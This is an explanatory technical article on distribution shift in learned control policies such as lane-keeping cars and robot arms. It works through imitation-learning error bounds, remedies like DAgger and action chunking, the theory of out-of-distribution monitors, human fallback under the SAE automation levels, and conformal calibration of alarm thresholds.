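# Distribution shift after deployment in learned control policies: monitoring for unfamiliar conditions, human fallback and re-collection of data

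## What changes after training and what is meant to catch it

A learned control policy is a trained model that repeatedly maps sensor readings to actions as a machine operates. Such policies control cars, robot arms and legged robots. Developers train them on data gathered over a limited period, with particular hardware in particular places, and then deploy them for years. During that time, cameras slip in their mounts, motors weaken and road crews repaint lanes. These changes cause distribution shift, a difference between the situations or sensor readings in the training data and those in deployment. Once a machine is in service, engineers have three main responses: a monitor that raises an alarm when operation looks unfamiliar or likely to fail, a person who takes over or gives guidance (human fallback), and the gathering of new training data from deployment conditions (re-collection).

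### A car that keeps its lane

In one example, a car has a single camera behind the windscreen and a neural network that steers while the driver works the pedals. The network's developers recorded skilled drivers and trained it to copy their steering, a method called behaviour cloning. The network receives the latest image and outputs a steering angle twenty times a second.

The *state* of this system, s, is the physical situation: where the car sits in its lane, which way it points, how fast it is going, how well the tyres grip. The network has no direct access to the state. It gets an *observation*, o, which here is the image, and the policy π turns that observation into an *action*, a. Leaving chance aside, three relations describe the whole drive:

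o = g(s), a = π(o), s′ = f(s, a)

Here g stands for the camera, s′ is the next state, and f covers everything between the steering command and the car's next position, from the steering motor to the tyres on the road. The next state produces the next image, so the policy's output helps determine its own next input. This is called a *closed loop*, and it distinguishes control from tasks like labelling photographs, where a wrong label doesn't change the next photograph.

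The policy's *state distribution* is how often the car is in each state while the policy is driving, which an engineer could estimate from many hours of logs. A good lane-keeping policy keeps the car near the middle of the lane nearly all the time. The human drivers who supplied the training data had their own state distribution, and the network learned from that one.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose a knock in a car park turns the camera two degrees to the right. Everything in the image moves left, as if the car were pointing too far right, so the policy steers left. The car ends up running parallel to the lane but left of its centre, at the offset where the policy again steers straight. Only g has changed; the road, the car and the network are the same. Dirt on the lens and a new camera model are also sensor changes, though dirt removes information, whereas turning the camera preserves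 nearly all of it but changes what it means.

Wear in the steering changes f instead. If a loose joint turns the wheels only three degrees for every four commanded, the car runs wide in bends. Each image still looks sharp and ordinary, at least until the car is well out of position, so a check on single images detects little.

Changes in the surroundings can affect both g and f. A wet road reflects street lamps into the camera and also reduces grip. New signs, or traffic signals that have lost power, don't affect the car's mechanics but do change the right action. Robot arms face the same problem indoors. The most capable current ones run on vision-language-action (VLA) policies, large models that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes these policies as highly sensitive to lighting,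 the shape and position of objects, and even the phrasing of the instruction.

The policy's own actions can cause the remaining kind of change. A slightly wrong steering angle puts the car half a metre to the right, where the human drivers seldom went. The network has few examples from there, so its next output is less reliable and the car may drift further. A change of driving style can also take a machine outside its data. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) imagines a delivery drone whose makers collect data with slow, cautious flying and use it to learn how others in the airspace react. If the drone then flies aggressively, those reactions no longer match the data. A machine can partly prevent this kind of shift by staying where its data are plentiful, but that doesn't help with a fault such as a dirty lens. The four kinds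 of change can also combine. A turned camera or a worn joint pushes the car into rarely recorded positions, and the policy's own errors then add to the original fault.

Statisticians instead classify shifts by whether the relation between an input x and its correct output y changes. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but p(y | x), the correct output for a given input, stays the same, while in *concept shift* p(y | x) itself changes. Sinha and colleagues give a camera model trained by day and used at night as an example of covariate shift, and slowly degrading actuators as an example of concept shift. The two classifications do not always correspond. Turning a camera changes the correct output even though only the sensor has moved, because an image that used to come from a centred car now comes from an off-centre one and requires different steering. Hodge, Paterson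 and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, likewise class blurred cameras and vibrating mounts as covariate shift but a changed camera angle as "semantic" shift, their term for changes on the output side. The distinction matters because, as Sinha and colleagues note, the usual methods for detecting odd inputs or low confidence generally apply only to covariate shift.

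### Monitors and how to score them

A policy that performs badly in new conditions becomes a safety problem when nothing signals the bad performance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, framed distributional shift in those terms. One of its examples is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does very poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes. The agenda's goal was that a model deployed on a new distribution should often do well, and that there should be some way to tell when it is doing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. *Concrete Problems* also criticises remedies that assume covariate shift. Nobody can test that assumption without knowing the correct outputs in deployment, so a system that relies on it can fail silently.

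Telling when a policy is performing badly is harder than spotting strange inputs. Sinha and colleagues observe that *out-of-distribution* (OOD) data has no agreed definition; in practice, it means data unlike the training data by some stated measure. Hodge and colleagues distinguish what the model has learned from its *operational design domain*, the roads, weather, hours and other conditions in which its designers intend it to work. In their example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the design domain, while a rare European sign with a handful of training images is inside the domain but may be outside what the model has learned. A network can also fail to learn a sign that is in the training data because of how its engineers tuned the training.

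A *novelty monitor* scores how unlike the training data the current input is. It has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but it is unlikely to flag the sign that the data cover and the network misreads. For that, engineers need a *failure monitor*, which scores how likely the policy is to fail, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. Conversely, Agia points out that a visible difference from the training data may cause no failure, and Sinha and colleagues contrast a drone that misses an unfamiliar bird far away with one that misses a nearby tree. Similarly, a lane-keeping car can drive normally past a garish new billboard even though the image is novel.

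Agia counts a monitor's successes by whole episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task or, for the car, one drive. The *miss rate* is the share of failing episodes that raise no alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe episodes that raise one. Suppose ten drives in a thousand end in a lane departure, and a monitor has a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It catches nine of the ten bad drives but also interrupts about fifty good ones, so most of the alarms a driver hears are false. An alarm a tenth of a second before the car crosses the line still counts as a catch, so Agia reports detection time separately.

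Many experiments report a single figure, *AUROC*, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failing case higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so it is useful for comparing monitors, but it does not show how many false alarms drivers will get at the threshold in use. Setting that threshold with any guarantee is a separate statistical problem.

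### Who takes over

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, provides the common vocabulary for road vehicles. It sorts driving automation by who does which part of the driving and who performs the *fallback*, the response when the system fails or leaves its design domain.

| Level | What the system does while engaged | Who is the fallback |
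|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Warns or intervenes briefly at most | The driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The driver, immediately |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who supervises throughout |
| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving within its design domain | A "fallback-ready user", after a request to intervene |
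| 4, high automation | Does all the driving within its design domain | The system |
| 5, full automation | Does all the driving wherever a human driver could manage | The system |

The lane-keeping car is at Level 1 because it steers continuously and does nothing else. Products that only nudge a drifting car back into its lane have a similar name but fall outside the driving-automation levels. At Levels 4 and 5, when the trip cannot or should not continue, the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state such as parked on the shoulder. (A May 2026 amendment proposal for the corresponding United Nations text, listed by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), uses "mitigated risk condition".) A driverless vehicle may also draw on *remote assistance*, in which a person elsewhere looks through the cameras, recognises the object in the lane as an empty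 bag, and clears the car to proceed. The vehicle still does the driving. SAE International reserves "remote driving" for cases where a distant person steers or brakes in real time.

How a fault is handled depends on the level of automation. In one of the standard's examples, a faulty brake caliper pulls the car to the left. At Level 2 the driver notices the drift and corrects it or switches the feature off, while at Level 4 the system must recognise the drift, correct it and bring the car to a stop. Level 3 is the delicate case because the user has no duty to watch the road until the system asks for help, after which it keeps driving for at least several seconds. SAE International compares this user to someone who hears a telephone ring without having been listening for it. If a camera slowly slips out of position without triggering a request or causing an obvious jolt, then by design no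 one is watching for the problem.

The levels also describe intended roles, so SAE still counts a Level 1 driver who stops watching the road as the driver. A level therefore identifies who should catch a failure, but not how often that person does. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found a gap between what J3016 provides and what its users understand and need, but concluded that a clearly better scheme would be hard to propose.

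### Three responses, one loop

Sinha and colleagues urge roboticists to judge the whole machine over time, instead of its individual learned parts, on three timescales: the moment of decision, the episode, and the long cycle in which engineers deploy, evaluate and retrain. For the lane-keeping car, one such cycle might begin when the camera slips, the monitor's score crosses its threshold, and the driver takes the wheel. The car would store the images from around the takeover. Engineers would later retrain the network on those images and recalibrate the monitor to suit the new network, or simply straighten the camera.

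Each step depends on the others. A monitor is useful only if a person or system can respond in the time left, and the response must itself be safe. For example, a drone that responds to an alarm by landing on a busy road is not much safer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that there may be no chance to ask a human in time-critical situations. Human fallback at Level 3 of driving automation assumes that the alarm comes early and is usually right, while at Levels 1 and 2 it assumes that the driver needs no alarm. A monitor that is itself a trained model and uses the same camera as the policy may fail when the policy does.

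Re-collecting data depends on a person or system marking the right moments to keep. A small drone cannot store everything it records, and Sinha and colleagues consider it insufficient to upload data only after an incident, because whole-system failures are rare even where the learned components err often. Retraining is also slow. Agia stresses that methods which retrain a policy on human corrections apply after failures have occurred, so the monitor and the human have to guard against failures until the policy is retrained.

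Regulators have begun to require part of this loop. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, which, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), oblige manufacturers to monitor their vehicles continuously in service and report on them. UN News (2026) gives the aim as assessing how automated vehicles perform in the real world. Whether monitoring, fallback and retraining do their jobs is an empirical matter, and the kinds of evidence on it suit different questions:

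- Theory: under stated assumptions, how far can a given change move the states a policy visits, and what error rates can a monitor guarantee?
- Experiments on machines: how much performance does a known change cost, which monitors notice it, and does retraining win the performance back? Researchers pick the changes, so the results cover only the ones they thought of.
- Experiments on people: how fast and how well does a person take over, and what makes that worse?
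- Fleet records: how often do handovers, stoppages and crashes occur in ordinary service? Here nobody controls the conditions, and causes are hard to separate.
- Accident investigations: how did a change, a missed warning and a late response combine on one particular day? Such an inquiry can go deep into a mechanism, but a single case gives no rate.

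## Theory: how a changed sensor, actuator or road moves the states a policy visits

The oldest results on shifting states are about a car whose camera, steering and road have not changed since training, so only the policy's own mistakes can shift the states it visits.

### How small mistakes compound

Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the expert, the driver it copies, on a fraction ε of the states in the expert's drives. A drive lasts T steps, and each step has a loss between 0 and 1 (say, 1 for a step outside the lane). If the policy's outputs did not affect its inputs, it would make about Tε mistakes per drive. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that in a closed loop the policy's total loss can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows as T²ε.

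The derivation is short. Put the policy and the expert in identical cars and give both the same gusts and bumps. As long as the two have agreed at every step, the cars are in the same state. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the policy's error rate on the expert's states at that step. After that, ε gives no information about how the policy will behave, because the engineers measured it only where the expert drove. At worst every remaining step costs 1, and T − t + 1 steps remain, counting the current one. Summing over t gives

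extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ ε_t = T²ε

where the last equality holds because the ε_t average to ε. For a drive of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, T²ε is 10, while Tε is only 0.1. A policy that agrees with the expert 99.9 per cent of the time could thus lose a tenth of the drive. (With mistakes spread evenly over the drive, the first sum comes to about 5, so these figures hold only up to a constant.)

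Some problems do show quadratic growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. In training the model receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. One mistake therefore makes every later prediction wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With the same T and ε, the formula for this example gives 4.7 expected mistakes.

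### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and Bagnell's proof breaks down at the first disagreement because the training data contain nothing about what comes next. The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is to collect data from the states that the policy itself visits. Their algorithm is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. For the lane-keeping car it would run as follows:

1. The expert drives. Engineers record each state with the expert's action and train a first policy on these pairs.
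2. The current policy drives for T steps, several times over. Optionally, the expert's action replaces the policy's at a random fraction of steps, and this fraction shrinks towards zero over the rounds.
3. For every state the car visited, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken there, even though the car may have done something else.
4. Engineers add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
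5. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

To bound the extra cost, imagine a drive in which the policy controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action, after which the expert is in charge either way. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the drive if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Each move of the handover then adds at most u times the chance of a wrong action, and T such moves turn an expert's drive into a policy's drive:

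extra cost ≤ uTε

This ε is the error rate on the policy's own states, which DAgger's training rounds are meant to reduce. How large u is depends on how easily an expert could recover from a wrong action. On a wide, empty road, an expert can correct a bad steering angle within a few steps, so u stays small however long the drive is. If the wrong action puts the car in a ditch, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

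With u = 1 and the same error rate, the worked example gives 0.1 instead of 10. This comparison somewhat favours DAgger, because its ε is the error of the best single policy on the states from all the rounds. Those states are more varied than the ones in the expert's drives, so DAgger's ε may well be higher than that of behaviour cloning. The full guarantee also has an added constant and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, or about a hundred here. Each round needs an expert who can say what to do while something else is driving. In later, human-gated versions, the person decides when to take control and supplies the corrections while driving.

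### When the quadratic penalty applies

Engineers have often seen plain behaviour cloning work well, which is hard to reconcile with a quadratic penalty. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* by dividing imitation problems into three regimes, each with unlimited data.

In the easy regime, the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, so enough data drives ε, and therefore T²ε, to zero. Spencer and colleagues found that the simulated benchmarks common in the field belong to this regime and that behaviour cloning solves them. Good scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well a policy will drive on real roads.

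In the hard regime, the model cannot match the expert, perhaps because the camera misses something the expert noticed, and the policy drifts into states that never occur in the demonstrations. More demonstrations of the same kind do not help. In the worst case, only querying the expert again keeps the error from growing quadratically with the length of the task.

Spencer and colleagues call the regime between these "Goldilocks". The model still cannot match the expert exactly, but the expert at least occasionally visits every state that the policy will visit. If the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, the extra cost of behaviour cloning is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. In the worked example, with u = 1, a C of 5 gives a bound of 0.5, while a C of 100 gives 10, which is no improvement on T²ε.

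Some mistakes compound much more than others. Spencer and colleagues describe a driving policy that receives its own previous action as an input. In the recordings, braking nearly always follows braking, so the policy learns to repeat its last action and scores very well on held-out data. On the road, one mistaken touch of the brake then leads to another, and the car keeps braking. For the Goldilocks regime, they propose running the policy in a simulator to find such errors and using the original demonstrations to correct for the shift, which makes error growth linear again without further queries to the expert. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) makes the related argument that a policy that is bound to make some mistakes must interact with its environment before anyone can learn which ones are serious. A simulator can provide that interaction only if it still resembles the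 machine, and one built before the camera slipped models the camera in its old position.

Spencer and colleagues suspect that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice, though they offer this as speculation.

### Actions that vary continuously

According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), work by Foster and colleagues (2024) shows that training on the log-loss, the usual objective for text models, can remove the error's dependence on the task length T in some settings. The analysis compares whole trajectories, so the error it measures already includes any accumulation along the way. But it requires a policy that can learn to reproduce the expert's actions exactly, with high probability.

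A policy can match the expert's action exactly when the actions are words or chess moves, but a steering angle is continuous. If the expert steered 3.00 degrees and the policy outputs 3.01, an all-or-nothing count records a mistake. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a smooth curve that a model must learn from n exact samples. The model's typical distance from the curve can shrink as 1/n, yet in the worst case it almost never outputs the exact value, so its all-or-nothing error rate stays at 100 per cent. The T²ε bound uses the same count, so for a steering policy ε could be close to 1 and the bound uninformative, even if the car drove well.

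The worst case is more severe when we measure how large the errors are. Simchowitz and colleagues begin with *stable* machines, in which every disturbance dies away, so that the effect of one from k steps ago is at most a constant times ρ^k, for some ρ below 1. They require the machine to be stable both on its own and under the expert's control. Even then, they proved, there are families of problems in which every method that learns a smooth, memoryless policy from demonstrations alone does badly on at least one problem. On that problem, the error in use is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling. If the machine may be unstable without control, the factor can be 2^T, whatever the learning method or type of policy. Ignoring constants, an error that grows by 5 per cent a step becomes a thousand times larger in 142 steps, or about seven seconds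 for a network that steers twenty times a second, while an error that doubles at every step grows that much in ten steps.

The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues uses two machines that look identical in the demonstrations. Each expert's policy stabilises its own machine but would destabilise the other. A method that learns only from the demonstrations has no way to distinguish the machines, so it must settle on one way of correcting errors, which makes errors grow on one of them. They also simulated such a system. As training went on, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error when controlling the system rose, and random commands did better than every learned policy they tried. They designed the system to be this hard, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

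### Remedies that leave the world alone

Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert can stabilise the machine and the expert's trajectories are sufficiently spread out around the ideal path. But good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their trajectories have little of this spread. The early driving network ALVINN, trained on such driving, would steer towards the edge of the road and fail to recover.

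*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) widens the range of states in the training data by adding random noise to the expert's commands during demonstrations, so that the expert has to keep correcting and the recordings contain recoveries. It trains a policy on a first batch of demonstrations, measures how the policy's actions differ from the expert's, shapes the noise to resemble those differences, and collects another batch. The paper proves that, for Gaussian noise and an expert whose behaviour the noise does not alter, this lowers an upper bound on the shift whenever the policy has some remaining error. It brings no benefit if the policy can copy the expert perfectly from the available data. In a test with four people teaching a robot to grasp objects in clutter, the method improved performance by 62 per cent over behaviour cloning. On a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's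 reward by 5 per cent during data collection, whereas DAgger ran policies that scored 80 per cent below the expert.

The noise may not need such careful shaping. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that a single round of demonstrations with plain, fixed noise is enough to keep error from growing exponentially when the dynamics are smooth and the expert stabilises the machine. The recordings must contain the expert's intended actions, without the added noise, and some demonstrations must be noise-free, because training only on noisy ones pulls the policy off the expert's path. On a simulated humanoid, this simple version was more reliable than DAgger or DART.

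For machines that are stable without control, Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't change the data. The policy outputs a short sequence of actions, and the machine completes it before the policy receives another observation. This method, called *action chunking*, is already common in robot arms. During a chunk, the policy cannot feed its own errors back into the machine, and the machine's natural stability damps them. If the chunks are long enough, the error in use stays within a constant factor of the training error, however long the task. They call chunking "not a silver bullet" because it depends on that stability, which robot arms usually get from a low-level controller that makes the arm follow the commanded positions.

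*Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) changes the training objective. It models the gap z between the current state and a nearby demonstrated state as ż = Az, where the matrix A combines the dynamics of the machine, the response of its surroundings and the slope of the policy. The real parts of A's eigenvalues give the gap's growth rates in different directions. Small gaps shrink if all these real parts are negative, so training minimises the usual copying error plus a penalty on every positive one. The guarantee is local and assumes that the robot has an accurate model of its own dynamics.

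All of these results assume that the relation between command and movement, f, and the relation between state and image are the same in the demonstrations and in use, so that only the policy's errors move the state distribution. Wear breaks that assumption. The pair of machines in Simchowitz and colleagues' proof represents uncertainty about a single, unchanging machine, but it can also represent one machine before and after a part wears. A policy that is stable with the first dynamics can be unstable with the second.

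### A lane-keeping car with worn steering

A small model makes this concrete. Let y be the car's distance to the right of the lane centre, in metres. Left alone, an offset grows by 2 per cent a step, because a car that points slightly off course keeps drifting. The slope of the road pushes the car a further 2 cm to the right each step. The policy steers back in proportion to the offset, and the *actuator gain* is the fraction of that correction which the steering delivers:

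y(t+1) = 1.02 y(t) − 0.1 × gain × y(t) + 0.02 m

The offset settles where the correction balances the push and the drift, at 0.02 / (0.1 × gain − 0.02) metres. The table lists this offset for several gains, along with the number of steps a disturbance, such as a gust, takes to fade by half.

| Actuator gain | Factor on an offset each step | Settled offset | Steps to halve a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
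| 1 (new) | 0.92 | 0.25 m | 8 |
| 0.75 | 0.945 | 0.36 m | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.67 m | 23 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 2.0 m | 69 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | None: it grows by 2 cm a step | Never |

Below a gain of 0.2 the factor exceeds 1, and the offset grows faster and faster.

The policy is the same in every row. Suppose it copies the expert's recorded rule perfectly, so that ε is zero. The bound then correctly gives zero extra cost, but only relative to the expert's old rule applied to the worn car, which would run just as wide. A human driver at half gain would notice the car running wide and turn the wheel further, and doubling the correction would bring the car back to 0.25 m. The training data don't include that adjustment. Noisy demonstrations on the new car wouldn't include it either, because they would show how to recover from a metre out with corrections too weak for the worn steering.

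Feedback also hides early wear. Losing the first quarter of the gain adds only 11 cm to the car's offset, because the policy responds to the larger offset with a larger command and makes up most of the loss. That increase is easy to mistake for ordinary wandering. A smaller loss of gain, from 0.5 to 0.3, adds 1.3 m. An engineer who looked only at lane position would get little warning until the gain was close to the limit. Slower recovery from gusts and a growing mismatch between the policy's commands and the car's response are earlier signs.

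Random gusts spread the car's position into a distribution around each settled value. Suppose each step adds a bell-shaped random push with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The new car, at full gain, then has a mean position of 0.25 m with a standard deviation of 0.13 m, while the worn car, at half gain, has a mean of 0.67 m and a standard deviation of 0.21 m. A car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide reaches the line at an offset of 0.85 m. The new car is past that point on the right in roughly one step in a million, and the worn car in nearly one step in five. In Spencer and colleagues' terms, C has become very large. A real network, which unlike this formula learns from examples, would have almost none showing what to do there.

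### A turned camera, a steeper road and two faults at once

A camera turned by 1° misplaces a point 20 m ahead by 20 × tan 1°, or about 0.35 m. Assume that the policy steers by where the lane centre appears at that distance and, for simplicity, treats the whole misplacement as an error in y. If the camera has turned to the left, the car seems to be 0.35 m further left than it is, and at full gain it settles 0.69 m to the right of centre. If the camera has turned to the right, the error more than offsets the effect of the road's slope, and the car settles 0.19 m to the left.

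The 0.69 m is almost the same as the 0.67 m that half gain produces, so a monitor cannot distinguish a slightly turned camera from badly worn steering by lane position alone. The two faults differ in how the car recovers. With the turned camera, a disturbance still halves in 8 steps, because the camera error shifts where the car settles without weakening the correction.

A steeper road also increases the settled offset. If the push doubles to 4 cm a step, the offset doubles to 0.5 m on the new car and 1.33 m at half gain.

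Faults that are each tolerable alone can combine to cause a failure. The camera error and the half gain each leave the car's average position inside the 0.85 m limit, but with both the car settles at 1.25 m. The car would therefore pass a test programme that introduced only one fault at a time.

### From worst cases to a particular car

In the model, wear also raises the u in DAgger's bound. Suppose one wrong steering command shifts the car by 10 cm. On the new car the shift fades, and the extra offset summed over all later steps is 0.1 / 0.08 = 1.25 metre-steps, however long the drive lasts. At half gain the sum is 3.3. At a gain of 0.2 the shift never fades and the sum grows with T, so the same mistake becomes unrecoverable even though neither the policy nor its error rate has changed. An estimate of u from the new car therefore can't be relied on for the worn one.

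For long drives, even a correct bound may be too large to be useful. An hour at twenty steps a second is 72,000 steps. With ε at 0.001, T²ε exceeds five million, although the total cost cannot be more than 72,000. The exponential results prove only that a certain family contains at least one badly behaved problem, and an engineer cannot easily tell whether a given car resembles it. In the lane-keeping model at full gain, small errors die away.

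A few physical quantities, such as the steering gain on a given day and the angle of the camera, determine how a particular car behaves. An engineer has to measure them on that car. The model uses invented numbers and leaves out delays, limits on the steering angle and everything else on the road. It also describes only the faults that someone thought to include in the equation.

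## Theory: what a monitor can detect and guarantee

Engineers building a novelty monitor usually have many examples of normal operation but none of the failures that will eventually occur. The monitor tests whether a new reading x comes from the training distribution, which the data describe, or from an alternative that nobody has specified. Without that alternative, even a perfect model of the training data does not fully define the test.

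### One alternative or every alternative

When both distributions are known, flagging x if the ratio p(x | alternative) / p(x | training) is large detects at least as much of the alternative as any other rule with the same false-alarm rate. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use an example in which the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the alternative is the same curve with mean 2. For the lane-keeping car, x could be the distance from its usual position, in standard deviations, and the alternative a fault that pushes it to the right. The ratio rises with x, so the best monitor flags large values of x and has an AUROC of 0.92. An engineer who knows only the training distribution would more naturally flag improbable values, which lie far from 0 on either side. That monitor's AUROC is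 0.86, because some of its false alarms come from the left, where this fault seldom takes the car.

If the fault pushes the car to the left instead, the two-sided monitor still has an AUROC of 0.86, while the other monitor's drops to 0.08, far worse than guessing. The two-sided monitor fails, however, when the position sensor sticks near its most common value, so that its readings follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Every reading then looks exceptionally normal, and the monitor's AUROC is 0.06.

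In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) considered alternatives that overlap with the training data, as the stuck sensor's readings do. They proved that if such alternatives are possible, no learning method can get arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every alternative, however much normal data it has. The training data are the same whichever fault comes later, so the learned monitor is too, but the best monitor depends on the fault.

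Ruling out overlap between normal and faulty readings is not enough, because any finite set of training examples has gaps. If the monitor accepts readings in a gap, it could miss a fault that produces them, and if it rejects them, it raises false alarms on normal readings that the sample missed. Fang and colleagues proved that, for standard neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and they conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works universally. A digital camera technically meets the finiteness condition, but it can produce so many images that this is no practical help.

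Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result for data that merely don't overlap, disproving a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. But they also proved that detection is learnable if every faulty reading lies more than some known distance τ from every normal one. Their procedure amounts to accepting any reading within τ of a training example and flagging the rest. It never misses a fault of that kind, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as training examples fill in the normal region. Detection is also learnable when the distributions are sufficiently smooth and don't overlap. They suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because benchmark data have these properties.

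The data needed can still be enormous. If τ is a tenth of a sensor's range, about ten well-spaced examples cover one sensor, but covering every combination of ten independent sensors could take around ten billion examples. The assumption of a gap also fits some changes better than others. An unfamiliar type of road sign may look clearly different from everything in the training data. A loosening camera mount, however, shifts the image gradually, so there is no gap at first.

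### Unfamiliar versus dangerous

Monitors for camera images usually use a trained network's internal features or its confidence rather than comparing raw pixels. Li and colleagues argue that neither measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. A large feature distance means the network's internal representation is unusual, and low confidence means no label scores clearly higher than the others. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both, so it may confidently label an aeroplane as a dog. In one of their tests, a network had been trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and a standard feature-distance score separated dogs from these classes with an AUROC of only 0.54.

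In their tests, larger models and more varied training data reduced such errors only slowly. A popular alternative is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that unlimited training data would remove uncertainty about the right network, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

They also identify a conflict between detecting a change and coping with it. Engineers want a driving policy to ignore shadows, for instance, but the better it does so, the less its features reveal about a change in shadows. Training a model to detect change can also make it worse at coping. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be unsure about unusual images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones fell by more than 10 per cent.

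Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found that even a perfect novelty monitor can miss a classifier's errors and reject its correct answers. They simulated such a monitor by using the true labels of familiar and unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, the monitor in most cases let through more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. With altered images, such as brightened or blurred ones, it let through more errors and also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the images lowered accuracy from 94 to 80 per cent, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for every wrong one. Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to score monitors by the errors they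 catch, which is the standard for a failure monitor.

Part of Li and colleagues' criticism matters less by that standard, because low confidence may be a useful sign of impending failure even if it is a poor sign of novelty. However, neither kind of monitor detects a mistake that the policy makes with high confidence.

Both groups tested classifiers. In a closed loop, unfamiliarity can be an even less reliable sign of danger. For example, worn steering can make the car run wide even though its images look ordinary.

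Novelty detection is useful because test results and bounds such as uTε hold only for conditions like those in which they were measured. The policy may do well in other conditions, but engineers have no evidence that it will. A novelty alarm indicates such conditions, which is a good reason to take precautions that disrupt the task little, such as slowing down. Novelty monitors also need no examples of failure, whereas many failure monitors learn from past failures and may not recognise a new kind.

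This defence allows unnecessary alarms and does not protect against errors in familiar conditions. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues therefore treat three kinds of monitor as complementary in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). For the lane-keeping car, a map and a rain sensor could check whether the car is within its operational design domain, a novelty monitor could look for unusual images within that domain, and a failure monitor could look for erratic steering commands.

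### Setting the alarm threshold

Whatever the monitor measures, someone has to decide how high a score should raise an alarm. *Conformal calibration* sets the threshold from ranked scores on held-out data:

1. Collect n safe drives that played no part in training the policy or the monitor, and record the highest score in each.
2. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
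4. Raise an alarm on a later drive if its score exceeds the threshold.

With 60 safe drives and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 54.9, so the threshold is the 55th smallest score.

This works because, if conditions have not changed, the score of a future safe drive is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in a ranking with the original 60, ignoring ties. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top six places, a probability of 6/61, or 9.8 per cent. This holds even if the score is poor at detecting unfamiliar conditions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) adds that the threshold becomes infinite when α is below 1/(n + 1). With 60 drives, a monitor can therefore guarantee a target below 1.6 per cent only by never raising an alarm.

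The 9.8 per cent is an average over all the sets of 60 drives that the engineers might have collected. The false-alarm rate for the set they have typically differs from this average by about 4 percentage points, so a rate of 14 per cent would be unsurprising.

The ranking argument assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 61 scores is equally likely. Independent drives in unchanging conditions satisfy this assumption. Each drive contributes only one score because successive images from the same drive closely resemble each other and so are not exchangeable.

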